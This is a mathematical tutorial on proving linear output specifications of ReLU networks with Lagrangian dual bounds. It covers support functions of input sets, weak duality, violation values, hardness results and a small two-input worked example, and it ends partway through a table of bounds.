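# Verifying linear output specifications of ReLU networks by dual optimisation

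## ReLU networks, input sets and upper bounds

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a chosen set. The property may be that an image classifier keeps its label when the pixels change slightly, or that a controller's command stays below a safe limit. Developers usually test a network on many inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so good results on a large sample may not carry over to new inputs.

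Verification by dual optimisation turns the property into a maximisation problem. The maximum measures how close the output can come to violating the requirement, or how far past the limit it can go. Computing this maximum exactly is hard, but duality provides provable upper bounds on it, and any upper bound within the permitted limit proves the property. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) developed this approach for feedforward networks with arbitrary activation functions in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. The account here covers only the ReLU.

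### The network and the requirement

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Write x⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input, a vector of real numbers. Each hidden layer k = 1, …, L − 1 multiplies the previous vector by a weight matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾, adds a bias vector b⁽ᵏ⁾, and then replaces every negative entry by zero:

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾)

The last layer has no such replacement step:

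f(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁾x⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁾

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which acts on each entry of z separately. Each entry of z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the pre-activation of one hidden unit. The unit is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is negative. Training has already fixed the weights and biases, so only x varies during verification.

If every hidden unit kept the same state over the whole input set, f would be a linear function plus a constant, and its maximum would be easy to find. The difficulty comes from units that switch. (Papers disagree about letters. Dvijotham and colleagues write z before the ReLU and x after it, as here, though they number the layers from 0; Liu and colleagues write ẑ before and z after.)

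A linear specification is a requirement of the form

cᵀf(x) + d ≤ 0 for every x in the input set X,

where the vector c and the number d are fixed. Classification fits this form. A classifier outputs one score per label and picks the highest. To state that label j never overtakes the true label i, set the j-th entry of c to 1, the i-th to −1, all others to 0, and d = 0. With ten labels there are nine such requirements, and a verifier can treat each one separately.

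### Input sets and the support function

The input set X is convex and compact. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and closed, and it is closed if it contains all its limit points. Compactness guarantees that a continuous function such as cᵀf(x) + d attains a maximum on X. A continuous function may have no maximum on a set that isn't compact, as with the function x on the open interval 0 < x < 1.

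Two kinds of input set cover most uses. A box allows each coordinate to vary independently within its own interval, |xᵢ − mᵢ| ≤ rᵢ, where m is the centre and rᵢ the half-width. An ℓ2 ball contains every point within Euclidean distance ε of a centre m. Dvijotham and colleagues allow any bounded set, convex or not, over which one can maximise a linear function efficiently. An example is the set of images that differ from a given one in at most k pixels, each by a limited amount.

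Maximising a linear function over X is the one operation on the input set that the later derivations need. Its result is the support function,

h_X(a) = max over x in X of aᵀx.

When a has length 1, this number measures how far X extends in the direction a. The support function of a nonempty compact convex set is finite for every a and satisfies h_X(ta) = t·h_X(a) for t ≥ 0. It also determines the set completely, and *A Ray Intersection Algorithm for Fast Growth Distance Computation Between Convex Sets* (2026) uses this to represent shapes in robotics by their support functions alone. The software toolbox *JuliaReach* (2019) pairs the function with its support vector, a point of the set where the maximum occurs.

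For a box the calculation takes one step. The sum aᵀx = Σ aᵢxᵢ has one term per coordinate, and the coordinates move independently, so each term can reach its own maximum. If aᵢ is positive, the best choice is xᵢ = mᵢ + rᵢ; if aᵢ is negative, it is xᵢ = mᵢ − rᵢ. Either way the term exceeds its value at the centre by rᵢ|aᵢ|. Hence

h_X(a) = aᵀm + Σ rᵢ|aᵢ|.

On the square [−1, 1]², with centre 0 and half-widths 1, the maximum of a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ is |a₁| + |a₂|. For a = (3, −2) this is 5, attained at the corner (1, −1). Checking all four corners gives the same answer, because a linear function on a polytope has a maximum at some vertex. But a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, which is 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 28 × 28 greyscale image. The formula needs only one multiplication and one addition per coordinate for each of its two sums.

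For the ℓ2 ball with centre m and radius ε, the support function is aᵀm + ε‖a‖₂, where ‖a‖₂ is the Euclidean length of a. The maximum is at the point a distance ε from m in the direction of a. For the unit disc and a = (3, −2), the support function is √13 ≈ 3.61, which is less than the value of 5 for the square because the disc fits inside the square.

In a classifier without hidden layers, the score for label i is wᵢᵀx + bᵢ, so the largest lead of label j over label i within the ball is exactly (wⱼ − wᵢ)ᵀm + bⱼ − bᵢ + ε‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖₂. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this formula as the basis of earlier verification algorithms and note that the worst case is hard to compute for nonlinear classifiers.

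### A running example

The smallest network that shows the difficulty has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The input x = (x₁, x₂) ranges over the square [−1, 1]². The hidden units have pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the output is

y = max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂).

The requirement is that y be at most 2.5 everywhere on the square. As a linear specification it has c = 1 and d = −2.5, and the largest value of y − 2.5 over the square is its violation value. Three inputs give these outputs:

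| Input (x₁, x₂) | z₁ | z₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, −0.6) | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both units are on at the first input, only the first unit at the next, and only the second unit at the last.

All three outputs are below 2.5, but this does not settle whether the output stays below 2.5 on the rest of the square, and more samples would not settle it either. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a function on the interval [0, 1] that equals 1 on a small set of total length ε and 0 elsewhere. The requirement that the function never exceed 0 is false, yet N independent uniform samples all miss the set with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is about 0.99 when ε is one millionth and N = 10,000. This function jumps, which the output of a ReLU network cannot do, but the argument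 also works for continuous functions. The combination max(0, x − s) − 2·max(0, x − s − w) + max(0, x − s − 2w) is a tent of width 2w that starts at s and is zero everywhere else, and w can be arbitrarily small.

### Upper bounds from Lagrangian relaxation

An upper bound on the maximum of a function over a set is any number that the function never exceeds on that set, so unlike a sample, it covers every point. In the running example, an upper bound of 2.4 on y would prove the requirement. An upper bound of 3 would not show whether the requirement holds, since y might reach 3 or the bound might be loose.

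Lagrangian relaxation is a general way of producing upper bounds. Suppose the problem is to maximise g(w) over all w in a set S that also satisfy an equation r(w) = 0, and suppose that the problem would be easy without the equation. Choose a vector λ with one entry, a multiplier, for each component of the equation. Add λᵀr(w) to the objective, drop the equation, and maximise over S alone:

D(λ) = max over w in S of [g(w) + λᵀr(w)].

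Points that break the equation may now compete, but each pays or gains an amount that λ sets. Weak duality is the fact that D(λ) is an upper bound on the true maximum g* whatever λ is. The proof takes two lines:

If w is in S and r(w) = 0, then g(w) = g(w) + λᵀr(w) ≤ D(λ).

This holds for every such w, including the best one, so g* ≤ D(λ).

The proof does not require g, r or S to be convex, and Boyd and Vandenberghe state the result in *Convex Optimization* for both convex and nonconvex problems. The multipliers of an equation can have either sign. For an inequality s(w) ≤ 0, the added term is −μs(w) with μ ≥ 0. This term is never negative at a permitted point, so the same two lines of proof hold with ≤ in place of the first equality.

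A small linear problem shows what the multiplier does. Maximise x₁ + 2x₂ over the square [−1, 1]² subject to x₁ + x₂ = 0. The permitted points form a diagonal of the square, and the best of them is (−1, 1), with value 1. Relaxing the equation leaves a linear function to maximise over a box, (1 + λ)x₁ + (2 + λ)x₂, so the support function of the square gives the answer directly:

D(λ) = |1 + λ| + |2 + λ|.

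Setting λ = 0 ignores the equation and gives a bound of 3. Setting λ = 1 gives 5, which is still valid but worse, and λ = −1 gives 1, the true maximum. The lecture slides *Duality*, from a 2009 MIT course on convex optimisation, derive the general case, in which relaxing the equations of a linear program over the box [−1, 1]ⁿ always leaves a sum of absolute values.

The best multipliers close the distance completely here because the problem is a linear program with at least one permitted point. Nonconvex problems offer no such assurance. Boyd and Vandenberghe use the example of dividing n items into two groups, where xᵢ = 1 or −1 records the group of item i. Take three items, and score 2 for each pair in different groups and −2 for each pair in the same group. The score is −2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃), and the best division separates two of the three pairs, for a total of 2. Now write the restriction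 to ±1 as the equations 1 − xᵢ² = 0 and relax them with all three multipliers equal to 1. The new objective simplifies to

3 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)²,

whose maximum over all real x is 3. No other multipliers give a lower bound. The relaxation loses the information that three numbers equal to ±1 cannot sum to zero, and it pays for this with a relaxation gap of 1, the best available bound minus the true maximum.

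Minimising D is a convex problem even when the original problem is not, because g(w) + λᵀr(w) is affine in λ for each fixed w, and a maximum of affine functions is convex. A search over the multipliers λ that stops early still returns a valid bound, because weak duality holds at every λ. In a ReLU network, the equations to relax are those that link one layer to the next.

### Sound and complete methods

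A sound bound is a number provably at or above the true maximum. A verification method is sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and so is the bound +∞. A complete method decides every instance correctly, given enough time. Liu and colleagues separate correctness from termination. Their complete solver never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist, while termination requires it to finish in finitely many steps.

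Dvijotham and colleagues describe their dual method as sound but incomplete, because its bound can be too loose to prove a true property. Solvers that exactly represent every ReLU find the true maximum but may need exponential time. In practice, complete tools often use bounds from incomplete methods. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025, computes such bounds quickly and splits a problem into cases when they are too loose.

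The scoring of that competition gives an idea of how much the field values soundness. Under the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150 points.

### Maximising throughout

From here on, we maximise and seek upper bounds. Many papers, including Boyd and Vandenberghe, minimise and seek lower bounds instead. We convert their results using the fact that the maximum of g equals minus the minimum of −g, so a lower bound ℓ on the minimum of −g becomes the upper bound −ℓ on the maximum of g.

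*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), for example, uses a margin that must stay positive, so it needs lower bounds. In the running example, the margin would be 2.5 − y, and a lower bound of 0.1 on it is equivalent to an upper bound of 2.4 on y. The two conventions differ only when y is exactly 2.5, which meets the requirement "at most 2.5" but gives a margin of 0, which the paper counts as a counterexample.

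## The violation value of a specification

A linear specification covers infinitely many inputs, but one number settles whether it holds. This number is the violation value,

v* = max over x in X of cᵀf(x) + d.

The specification requires cᵀf(x) + d ≤ 0 for every input x in X. Since v* is the maximum of cᵀf(x) + d over X, the specification holds exactly when v* ≤ 0. If v* > 0, any input that attains the maximum violates it.

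### Why the maximum exists

The network's output is continuous in x, because the network is a composition of affine maps and the continuous function max(0, z). Since X is nonempty and compact, v* is finite and at least one worst input exists.

An example from Dvijotham and colleagues lacks this guarantee. To express that a one-output network never decreases as its inputs grow, they fix a nominal input x̄ and require f(x̄) − f(x) ≤ 0 for every x that is at least x̄ in each coordinate, so c = −1 and d = f(x̄). This input set is unbounded, although their method assumes a bounded one. For the network f(x) = −max(0, x) with x̄ = 0, the violation at x is x, which has no maximum over the input set.

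Such a set also makes it harder to verify networks that satisfy the requirement. Its support function is infinite in every direction with a positive coordinate, so a dual bound that relies on this function is +∞ for many choices of multipliers. The usual remedy is to restrict x to a box containing every input the system can receive.

### The exact value in the running example

In the running example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the limit on y is 2.5. Since max(0, z) ≤ |z|,

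y ≤ |z₁| + |z₂|.

For any two numbers, |z₁| + |z₂| is the larger of |z₁ + z₂| and |z₁ − z₂|. These are 2|x₁| and 2|x₂|, and neither exceeds 2 on the square. So y ≤ 2 everywhere. The input (1, 0.5) gives y = 2, which means that the bound is exact and

v* = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

The requirement holds. The worst input is not unique, because everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1 the pre-activations 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂ are nonnegative and add up to 2.

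Bounding the two units separately would not have been enough. The largest value of z₁ is 2, at the corner (1, 1), and the largest value of z₂ is also 2, at (1, −1). Adding them gives y ≤ 4 and an upper bound of 1.5 on v*, which is too loose to prove the specification. The exact proof uses the fact that no input makes both units equal to 2.

### Sign and scale

When v* is negative, −v* is the margin by which the worst input meets the requirement. When v* = 0, the worst input lies exactly on the limit and the specification still holds. Changing the limit in the running example from 2.5 to 2 produces this case. It is the most awkward case for a verifier because no counterexample exists and only an upper bound of exactly 0 gives a proof. In a classifier, v* = 0 means that two labels tie at some input. A developer who counts a tie as a failure can set d to a small positive number, so that the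 specification requires the correct label to lead by at least that much.

The size of v* means little without the scale of c, because multiplying c and d by the same positive number t multiplies v* by t but leaves the requirement unchanged. With c = 10 and d = −25, the running example has v* = −5, but the network is no safer than it was with the original c and d. Dividing v* by the length of c removes this dependence on scale. If v* ≤ 0, then −v*/‖c‖₂ is the shortest Euclidean distance from any reachable output to the boundary cᵀy + d = 0.

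That distance still depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 multiplies every score by 10, and also v* when d = 0, without changing any label. A more negative v* is therefore not evidence that one classifier is more robust than another. Relaxation gaps scale in the same way, so whether a gap of 0.01 matters depends on the network.

### Translating properties into c and d

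If label j must never overtake label i, c selects the difference between their two scores. The last layer is affine, so the objective is

cᵀf(x) + d = (W⁽ᴸ⁾ᵀc)ᵀx⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + cᵀb⁽ᴸ⁾ + d,

and the vector W⁽ᴸ⁾ᵀc is row j of the last weight matrix minus row i. A verifier can thus treat the score difference as the output of a network with a single output. Bounding the two scores separately would be weaker, since the input that maximises one score need not minimise the other.

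Aircraft collision avoidance requires a different kind of specification. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as the case study for their solver. Its neural version is a family of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Suppose such a network receives the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and scores five advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Let y₁ be the score for "clear of conflict". One possible rule is that y₁ must be at most a threshold T whenever the other aircraft is distant and slow. The condition "distant and slow" defines a box of inputs, and the bound on y₁ has c = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and d = −T.

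A relational specification compares several runs. Suppose a developer replaces a network f with a smaller network g, each with a single output, and wants the outputs to differ by at most δ on every input in X. Placing the two networks side by side produces one larger network with output (f(x), g(x)). Both halves take the same input x, and no weights connect them after that. If one network has fewer layers, extra ReLUs can carry its last hidden values forward unchanged, since those values are never negative. The requirement |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ then becomes two linear specifications, with c = (1, −1) and c = (−1, 1), and d = −δ in both.

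*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) distinguishes this comparison of different networks from properties that involve several runs of one network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies one such single-network property, global robustness, which requires that one chosen output differ by at most δ whenever two inputs x and x̂ from a box differ by at most ε in every coordinate. The construction uses two copies of the network, with the pair (x, x̂) as the joint input. The permitted pairs form a convex compact set, though not a box. Its support function is still easy to compute, because each coordinate pair (xₖ, x̂ₖ) ranges over a polygon with at most six corners, independently of the other coordinates.

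In the running example with ε = 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2, because y = 2x₁ where both units are on and y changes no faster elsewhere. Without the link between the copies, we know only that each output lies between 0 and 2, which allows a difference of 2. The same construction can test monotonicity. Maximising f(x) − f(x′) over all pairs in a box with x′ ≥ x tests every nominal input at once, and the set of pairs is compact.

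### Several constraints

Suppose the advisory network must always choose "clear of conflict" in some region. Then y₁ − yₖ ≤ 0 must hold for each of the other four advisories k (allowing ties). This conjunction splits into four separate maximisations, each of which can have its own multipliers. The largest violation over all inputs and all four constraints equals the largest of the four violation values, because the order of the two maxima does not matter.

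The opposite rule, that the network never choose "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is close ahead, is a disjunction. At every input, at least one other advisory must score no higher than y₁, but it need not be the same advisory each time. Write sₖ(x) for the left side of the k-th constraint sₖ(x) ≤ 0. The quantity to bound is then

max over x in X of minₖ sₖ(x).

The violation value of a disjunction is at most the smallest of its constraints' separate violation values, and it can be strictly smaller. For example, every x in the interval [−1, 1] satisfies "x ≤ 0 or −x ≤ 0", but each constraint on its own has a violation value of 1.

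A weighted average can sometimes prove a disjunction. If the weights λₖ are nonnegative and add up to 1, the smallest sₖ(x) is at most Σ λₖsₖ(x), so showing that the average is at most 0 proves the disjunction. Weights of one half prove the example, since the average of x and −x is always 0.

Banerjee and Singh use such weights against universal adversarial perturbations, single changes designed to cause errors on many images. For two images, the requirement is that no shared perturbation make the network misclassify both. This can hold even if each image has a harmful perturbation of its own, but then examining the images one at a time cannot prove it. Their method replaces each run of the network with a linear bound and then chooses the weights. If the two bounds are fixed and together imply the requirement, some pair of weights proves it.

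With the networks themselves, weights may fail. Suppose that one input gives (s₁, s₂) = (3, −1) and another gives (−1, 3). Both satisfy the disjunction, but the first requires λ₁ ≤ 1/4 and the second requires λ₁ ≥ 3/4. An exact alternative is to compute the minimum with more ReLUs, through the identity

min(s₁, s₂) = s₁ − max(0, s₁ − s₂),

where s₁ itself is max(0, s₁) − max(0, −s₁). The disjunction then becomes a single linear specification of a slightly larger network. Another exact method divides X into parts and proves a different constraint on each part.

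Kaulen and colleagues explain that each file used in the annual verification competition specifies the conditions for a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists. This reverses the roles of "and" and "or". Robustness is a conjunction when stated as a requirement, but the file expresses its violation as a disjunction in which any one of the other labels wins.

### Bounds from both sides

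Every input x in X gives a lower bound on v*, namely cᵀf(x) + d, and every choice of multipliers in a dual gives an upper bound. If ℓ and u are the best lower and upper bounds found so far, then ℓ ≤ v* ≤ u. If u ≤ 0, the specification is true. If ℓ > 0, it is false, and the input that produced ℓ is a counterexample. If ℓ ≤ 0 < u, the bounds do not determine whether it is true.

In the running example, the input (1, 0.5) gives ℓ = −0.5. Bounding the units separately gives u = 1.5, which leaves the requirement undecided. All reachable outputs lie in the half-space cᵀy + d ≤ u. In *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) state the general principle that a network is safe if some set containing all its reachable outputs avoids the unsafe region. They use boxes as the containing sets, whereas a dual bound limits the outputs only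 in the direction c.

Refuting a specification requires less trust in the verifier than proving it, because anyone can run the network on the proposed counterexample. The competition's organisers did this and ignored the output values that the tools reported. When tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. The same check matters inside a verifier, because solving a relaxed problem may produce an input that breaks the requirement only in the relaxation. Fukuda and colleagues therefore run the network on each resulting pair to see whether the violation is real.

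These verdicts put limits on the adversarial error rate, the share of test images for which a permitted change produces a wrong label. The share of images with a known counterexample is a lower limit, and adding the undecided images gives an upper limit. Dvijotham and colleagues measured both for image classifiers, using a gradient-based attack for the lower limit and allowing 300 seconds for each combination of image and target label. For networks with smooth activation functions, the two limits were nearly equal when each pixel could change by up to 2 units.

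### Why the maximum is hard to compute

A maximisation is convex when its objective is concave and its permitted set is convex. In the running example y is convex in x, not concave, and output weights of mixed sign usually make the objective neither. At (−0.5, 0) both units are off and y is 0 throughout a small neighbourhood, so a search that follows the gradient stops there, with a lower bound of −2.5 on v*. Treating the ReLU as a constraint does not make the problem convex either, because the points (z, x) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) satisfy x = max(0, z) but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not.

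No cleverer search is likely to work quickly on every network, because the problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, in other words that P ≠ NP. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact construction that shows the hardness. It starts from MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible join different groups. Each node i receives an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and each edge receives two hidden units whose sum is

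max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The network adds these terms over all edges. If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of edges between the two groups. Fractional inputs cannot give a larger output, because the output is convex in each coordinate, so each coordinate in turn can be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering it. The maximum is therefore the size of the largest cut, and verifying "output at most k" decides whether a cut with more than k edges exists. For a triangle the maximum is 2, as in the earlier example of dividing three items into two groups.

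Katz and colleagues gave the first hardness proof for ReLU networks in *Reluplex*; the proof by Dvijotham and colleagues covers only sigmoid units. Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the problem is hard even with one layer and very simple specifications. A list of which hidden units are on is a short proof of a violation, because a linear program can use it to find the input. Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no upper bound computable in polynomial time equals v* for every network, so every efficient dual has a positive relaxation gap on some networks.

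The maximum is also hard to approximate. An algorithm that estimated it to within some factor, even a million, would reveal whether it is positive, which is the original question. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) credits the NP-hardness of such approximation to the earlier *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). An additive error is meaningful only once the scale of the output is fixed. For networks with outputs between 0 and 1, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that approximating the worst-case output to within any fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gives a related result for the largest safe radius around an input instead of v*. With distance measured by the sum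 of absolute changes, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this radius to within a factor of about ln n for n neurons, unless P = NP.

Bournez and colleagues show that verification remains hard even when every hidden layer has at most four units, as long as the network may be deep. They also consider a network whose output is repeatedly fed back as input, as happens when a controller acts in a loop. If the number of repetitions has no limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the state ever enters a given region.

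The exact maximum is easier to compute when the network has few inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off across a hyperplane in the input space, and these hyperplanes cut the space into cells where the layer is affine. Later layers cut the cells further. Solving one linear program per final cell gives the exact maximum. With one hidden layer of 100 units, there are at most 5,051 cells for two inputs, but about 19 trillion for ten. For L layers of width at most n and m inputs, Froese and colleagues give a running time of n^((L−1)m) times a polynomial and prove that this is essentially the best possible. Their proof of optimality assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves every satisfiability problem with v variables and three literals per clause in time 2^(o(v)), where the exponent grows more slowly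 than v.

For networks with one hidden layer, their proof turns a graph search problem into a network with very few inputs. The graph's nodes have k colours, and the problem is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. The nodes are numbered so that no two pairs have the same sum (1, 2 and 4 would do for three nodes), so each sum identifies a single edge. The network has one input per colour, and its output is a sum of narrow tent functions of height 1. Some tents peak when an input equals the number of a node of its colour, and others peak when the sum of two inputs equals the sum for an edge between nodes of those colours. With three colours, the maximum output is 6 if the required nodes exist and at most 5 if they do not. A fast method for networks with few inputs would therefore also find such groups of nodes quickly.

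All these constructions use carefully chosen weights, but Soltanalian shows that verification remains hard in the worst case when independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), is added to every weight and bias. The underlying network encodes a logical formula with m clauses, and its maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at least a tenth of the clauses fail under every assignment. A threshold can be placed between these cases, at least m/60 from the maximum in either. The noise also shifts the output in proportion to m, but by less than this margin with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), which leaves the correct answer unchanged. So no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network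 perturbed in this way, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. The theorem allows an adversary to choose the network before the noise is added, and it does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

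## Lagrangian relaxation of the layer equations

The violation value is hard to compute because each layer depends on the one before it. If the input, the pre-activations and the ReLU outputs could vary independently, the maximisation would split into problems small enough to solve by hand. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore obtain an upper bound on v* by moving the equations that link the layers into the objective, each with its own multiplier, and keeping only the input set and an interval for each hidden unit as constraints.

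### Relaxing the equations

Start by treating every intermediate value in the network as a separate variable. The violation value is then the answer to this problem:

maximise gᵀx⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + d′

subject to x⁽⁰⁾ in X and, for k = 1, …, L − 1,

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾)

The vector g = W⁽ᴸ⁾ᵀc and the number d′ = cᵀb⁽ᴸ⁾ + d account for the affine last layer. The problem is no easier than before, since x⁽⁰⁾ still determines every other variable.

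The method also needs hidden-unit bounds l and u, such that a unit's pre-activation z satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the set. Interval arithmetic can find them with little computation. The unit's output then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). Adding these intervals to the original problem as constraints doesn't change its maximum, because the layer equations already imply them. The relaxed problem no longer enforces the equations, so it depends on the intervals.

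Now attach a vector of multipliers μ⁽ᵏ⁾ to each affine equation and a vector λ⁽ᵏ⁾ to each ReLU equation. The last hidden layer needs no λ, because max(0, z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾) can replace x⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ in the objective. The relaxed objective is

gᵀmax(0, z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾) + d′ + Σₖ μ⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀ(z⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ᵏ⁾) + Σₖ λ⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀ(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾)),

where the first sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1 and the second from k = 1 to L − 2. Call its maximum D(μ, λ). The maximisation is over all x⁽⁰⁾ in X and all hidden values within their intervals, whether or not they fit together as the values of one run of the network.

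### Three kinds of small problem

The relaxed objective contains no products of different variables, so grouping its terms by variable splits the maximisation into independent parts.

**The input.** The vector x⁽⁰⁾ appears only in −(W⁽¹⁾ᵀμ⁽¹⁾)ᵀx⁽⁰⁾. This is a linear function on X, so its maximum is the support function h_X(−W⁽¹⁾ᵀμ⁽¹⁾).

**The ReLU outputs.** For k = 1, …, L − 2, the vector x⁽ᵏ⁾ appears once in its own ReLU equation and once in the affine equation of the next layer. Its coefficient is

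a⁽ᵏ⁾ = λ⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ᵀμ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

The function to be maximised is linear over a box, so at the maximum each entry takes the upper end of its interval where its coefficient is positive and the lower end where it is negative. Let B⁽ᵏ⁾ be this maximum. An unstable unit, one with l < 0 < u, has an output between 0 and u, so it adds u·max(0, a) to B⁽ᵏ⁾, where a is its coefficient.

**The pre-activations.** Each hidden unit leaves a problem in one variable,

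R(μ, λ) = max over l ≤ z ≤ u of μz − λ·max(0, z),

where μ and λ are now the unit's own two numbers. In the last hidden layer, λ is minus the unit's entry in g. The function is a straight line with slope μ to the left of 0 and a straight line with slope μ − λ to the right. A straight line on an interval is largest at an end, so only l, 0 and u need checking. For an unstable unit this gives

R(μ, λ) = max(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u).

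If the unit is always on or always off, its function is a single line on [l, u], and checking l and u is enough.

Adding the parts and the leftover constants gives the dual function,

D(μ, λ) = h_X(−W⁽¹⁾ᵀμ⁽¹⁾) + Σₖ B⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σ R(μ, λ) − Σₖ μ⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀb⁽ᵏ⁾ + d′,

where the sum of R runs over all hidden units. The main cost of evaluating it is one multiplication by each transposed weight matrix, about as much work as one backward pass in training. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units has 300 multipliers, 200 in μ and 100 in λ.

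Solving the one-dimensional problem exactly can tighten the bound considerably. Liu and colleagues also give a simpler formula for general activation functions. For a ReLU, it maximises μz and −λ·max(0, z) separately and adds the results. The sum is still an upper bound, but the two terms may reach their maxima at different values of z. In the running example, at the best multipliers, the simpler formula gives an output bound of 7, while the exact formula gives 3.

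### Why every choice of multipliers gives a bound

The proof of weak duality also applies here. For any input x in X, the network's hidden values lie in their intervals and satisfy every layer equation, so the multiplier terms vanish and the relaxed objective equals cᵀf(x) + d. Hence v* ≤ D(μ, λ) for all μ and λ, and any choice with D(μ, λ) ≤ 0 proves the specification.

The proof assumes that the intervals are correct. Suppose someone wrongly gave both units of the running example the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. With all multipliers at zero, the formula would return an output bound of 1, although the input (1, 0.5) produces an output of 2.

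D is also convex, because it is a maximum of affine functions of the multipliers. Each multiplier can be any real number, so we can minimise D without constraints. A descent method therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Dvijotham and colleagues call the method "anytime", because a program can stop the search at any step and keep the smallest value of D found so far. How tight the bound is after a fixed time depends on how the dual is set up. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), De Palma, Bunel and colleagues construct another dual with the same best value. They prove that, for ReLU networks, each bound found with the 2018 dual has a corresponding bound in theirs that is at least as tight.

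The multipliers can come from any source, even one that offers no guarantees. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal et al., 2018) trains a second neural network to produce them. This network takes the hidden values and the correct label for an image and outputs multipliers in a single forward pass, which avoids a separate optimisation for every image. Errors in its output can loosen the bound but cannot make it false. The method would not work if the multipliers had to satisfy constraints exactly, because a neural network's output is only approximate.

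Shortcuts in the inner maximisations are riskier because an underestimate of D may lie below v*. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) allows approximate inner solutions during the search but requires the final evaluation to be exact or an overestimate. For ReLU units, the three-point check meets this requirement, apart from rounding errors.

### The running example

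The running example has one hidden layer, so there are no ReLU outputs to relax and no λ to choose. Both output weights are 1, which fixes λ = −1 for each unit. Both pre-activations, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, range over [−2, 2]. The biases are zero and the input set is the square, so the input term is

h_X(−W⁽¹⁾ᵀμ) = |μ₁ + μ₂| + |μ₁ − μ₂|,

and each unit contributes max(−2μⱼ, 0, 2μⱼ + 2). Adding these three terms gives a bound on the output y, and subtracting 2.5 gives a bound on v*.

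| μ | Input term | Both units | Bound on y | Bound on v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| (−1/4, −1/4) | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| (−1/2, −1/2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
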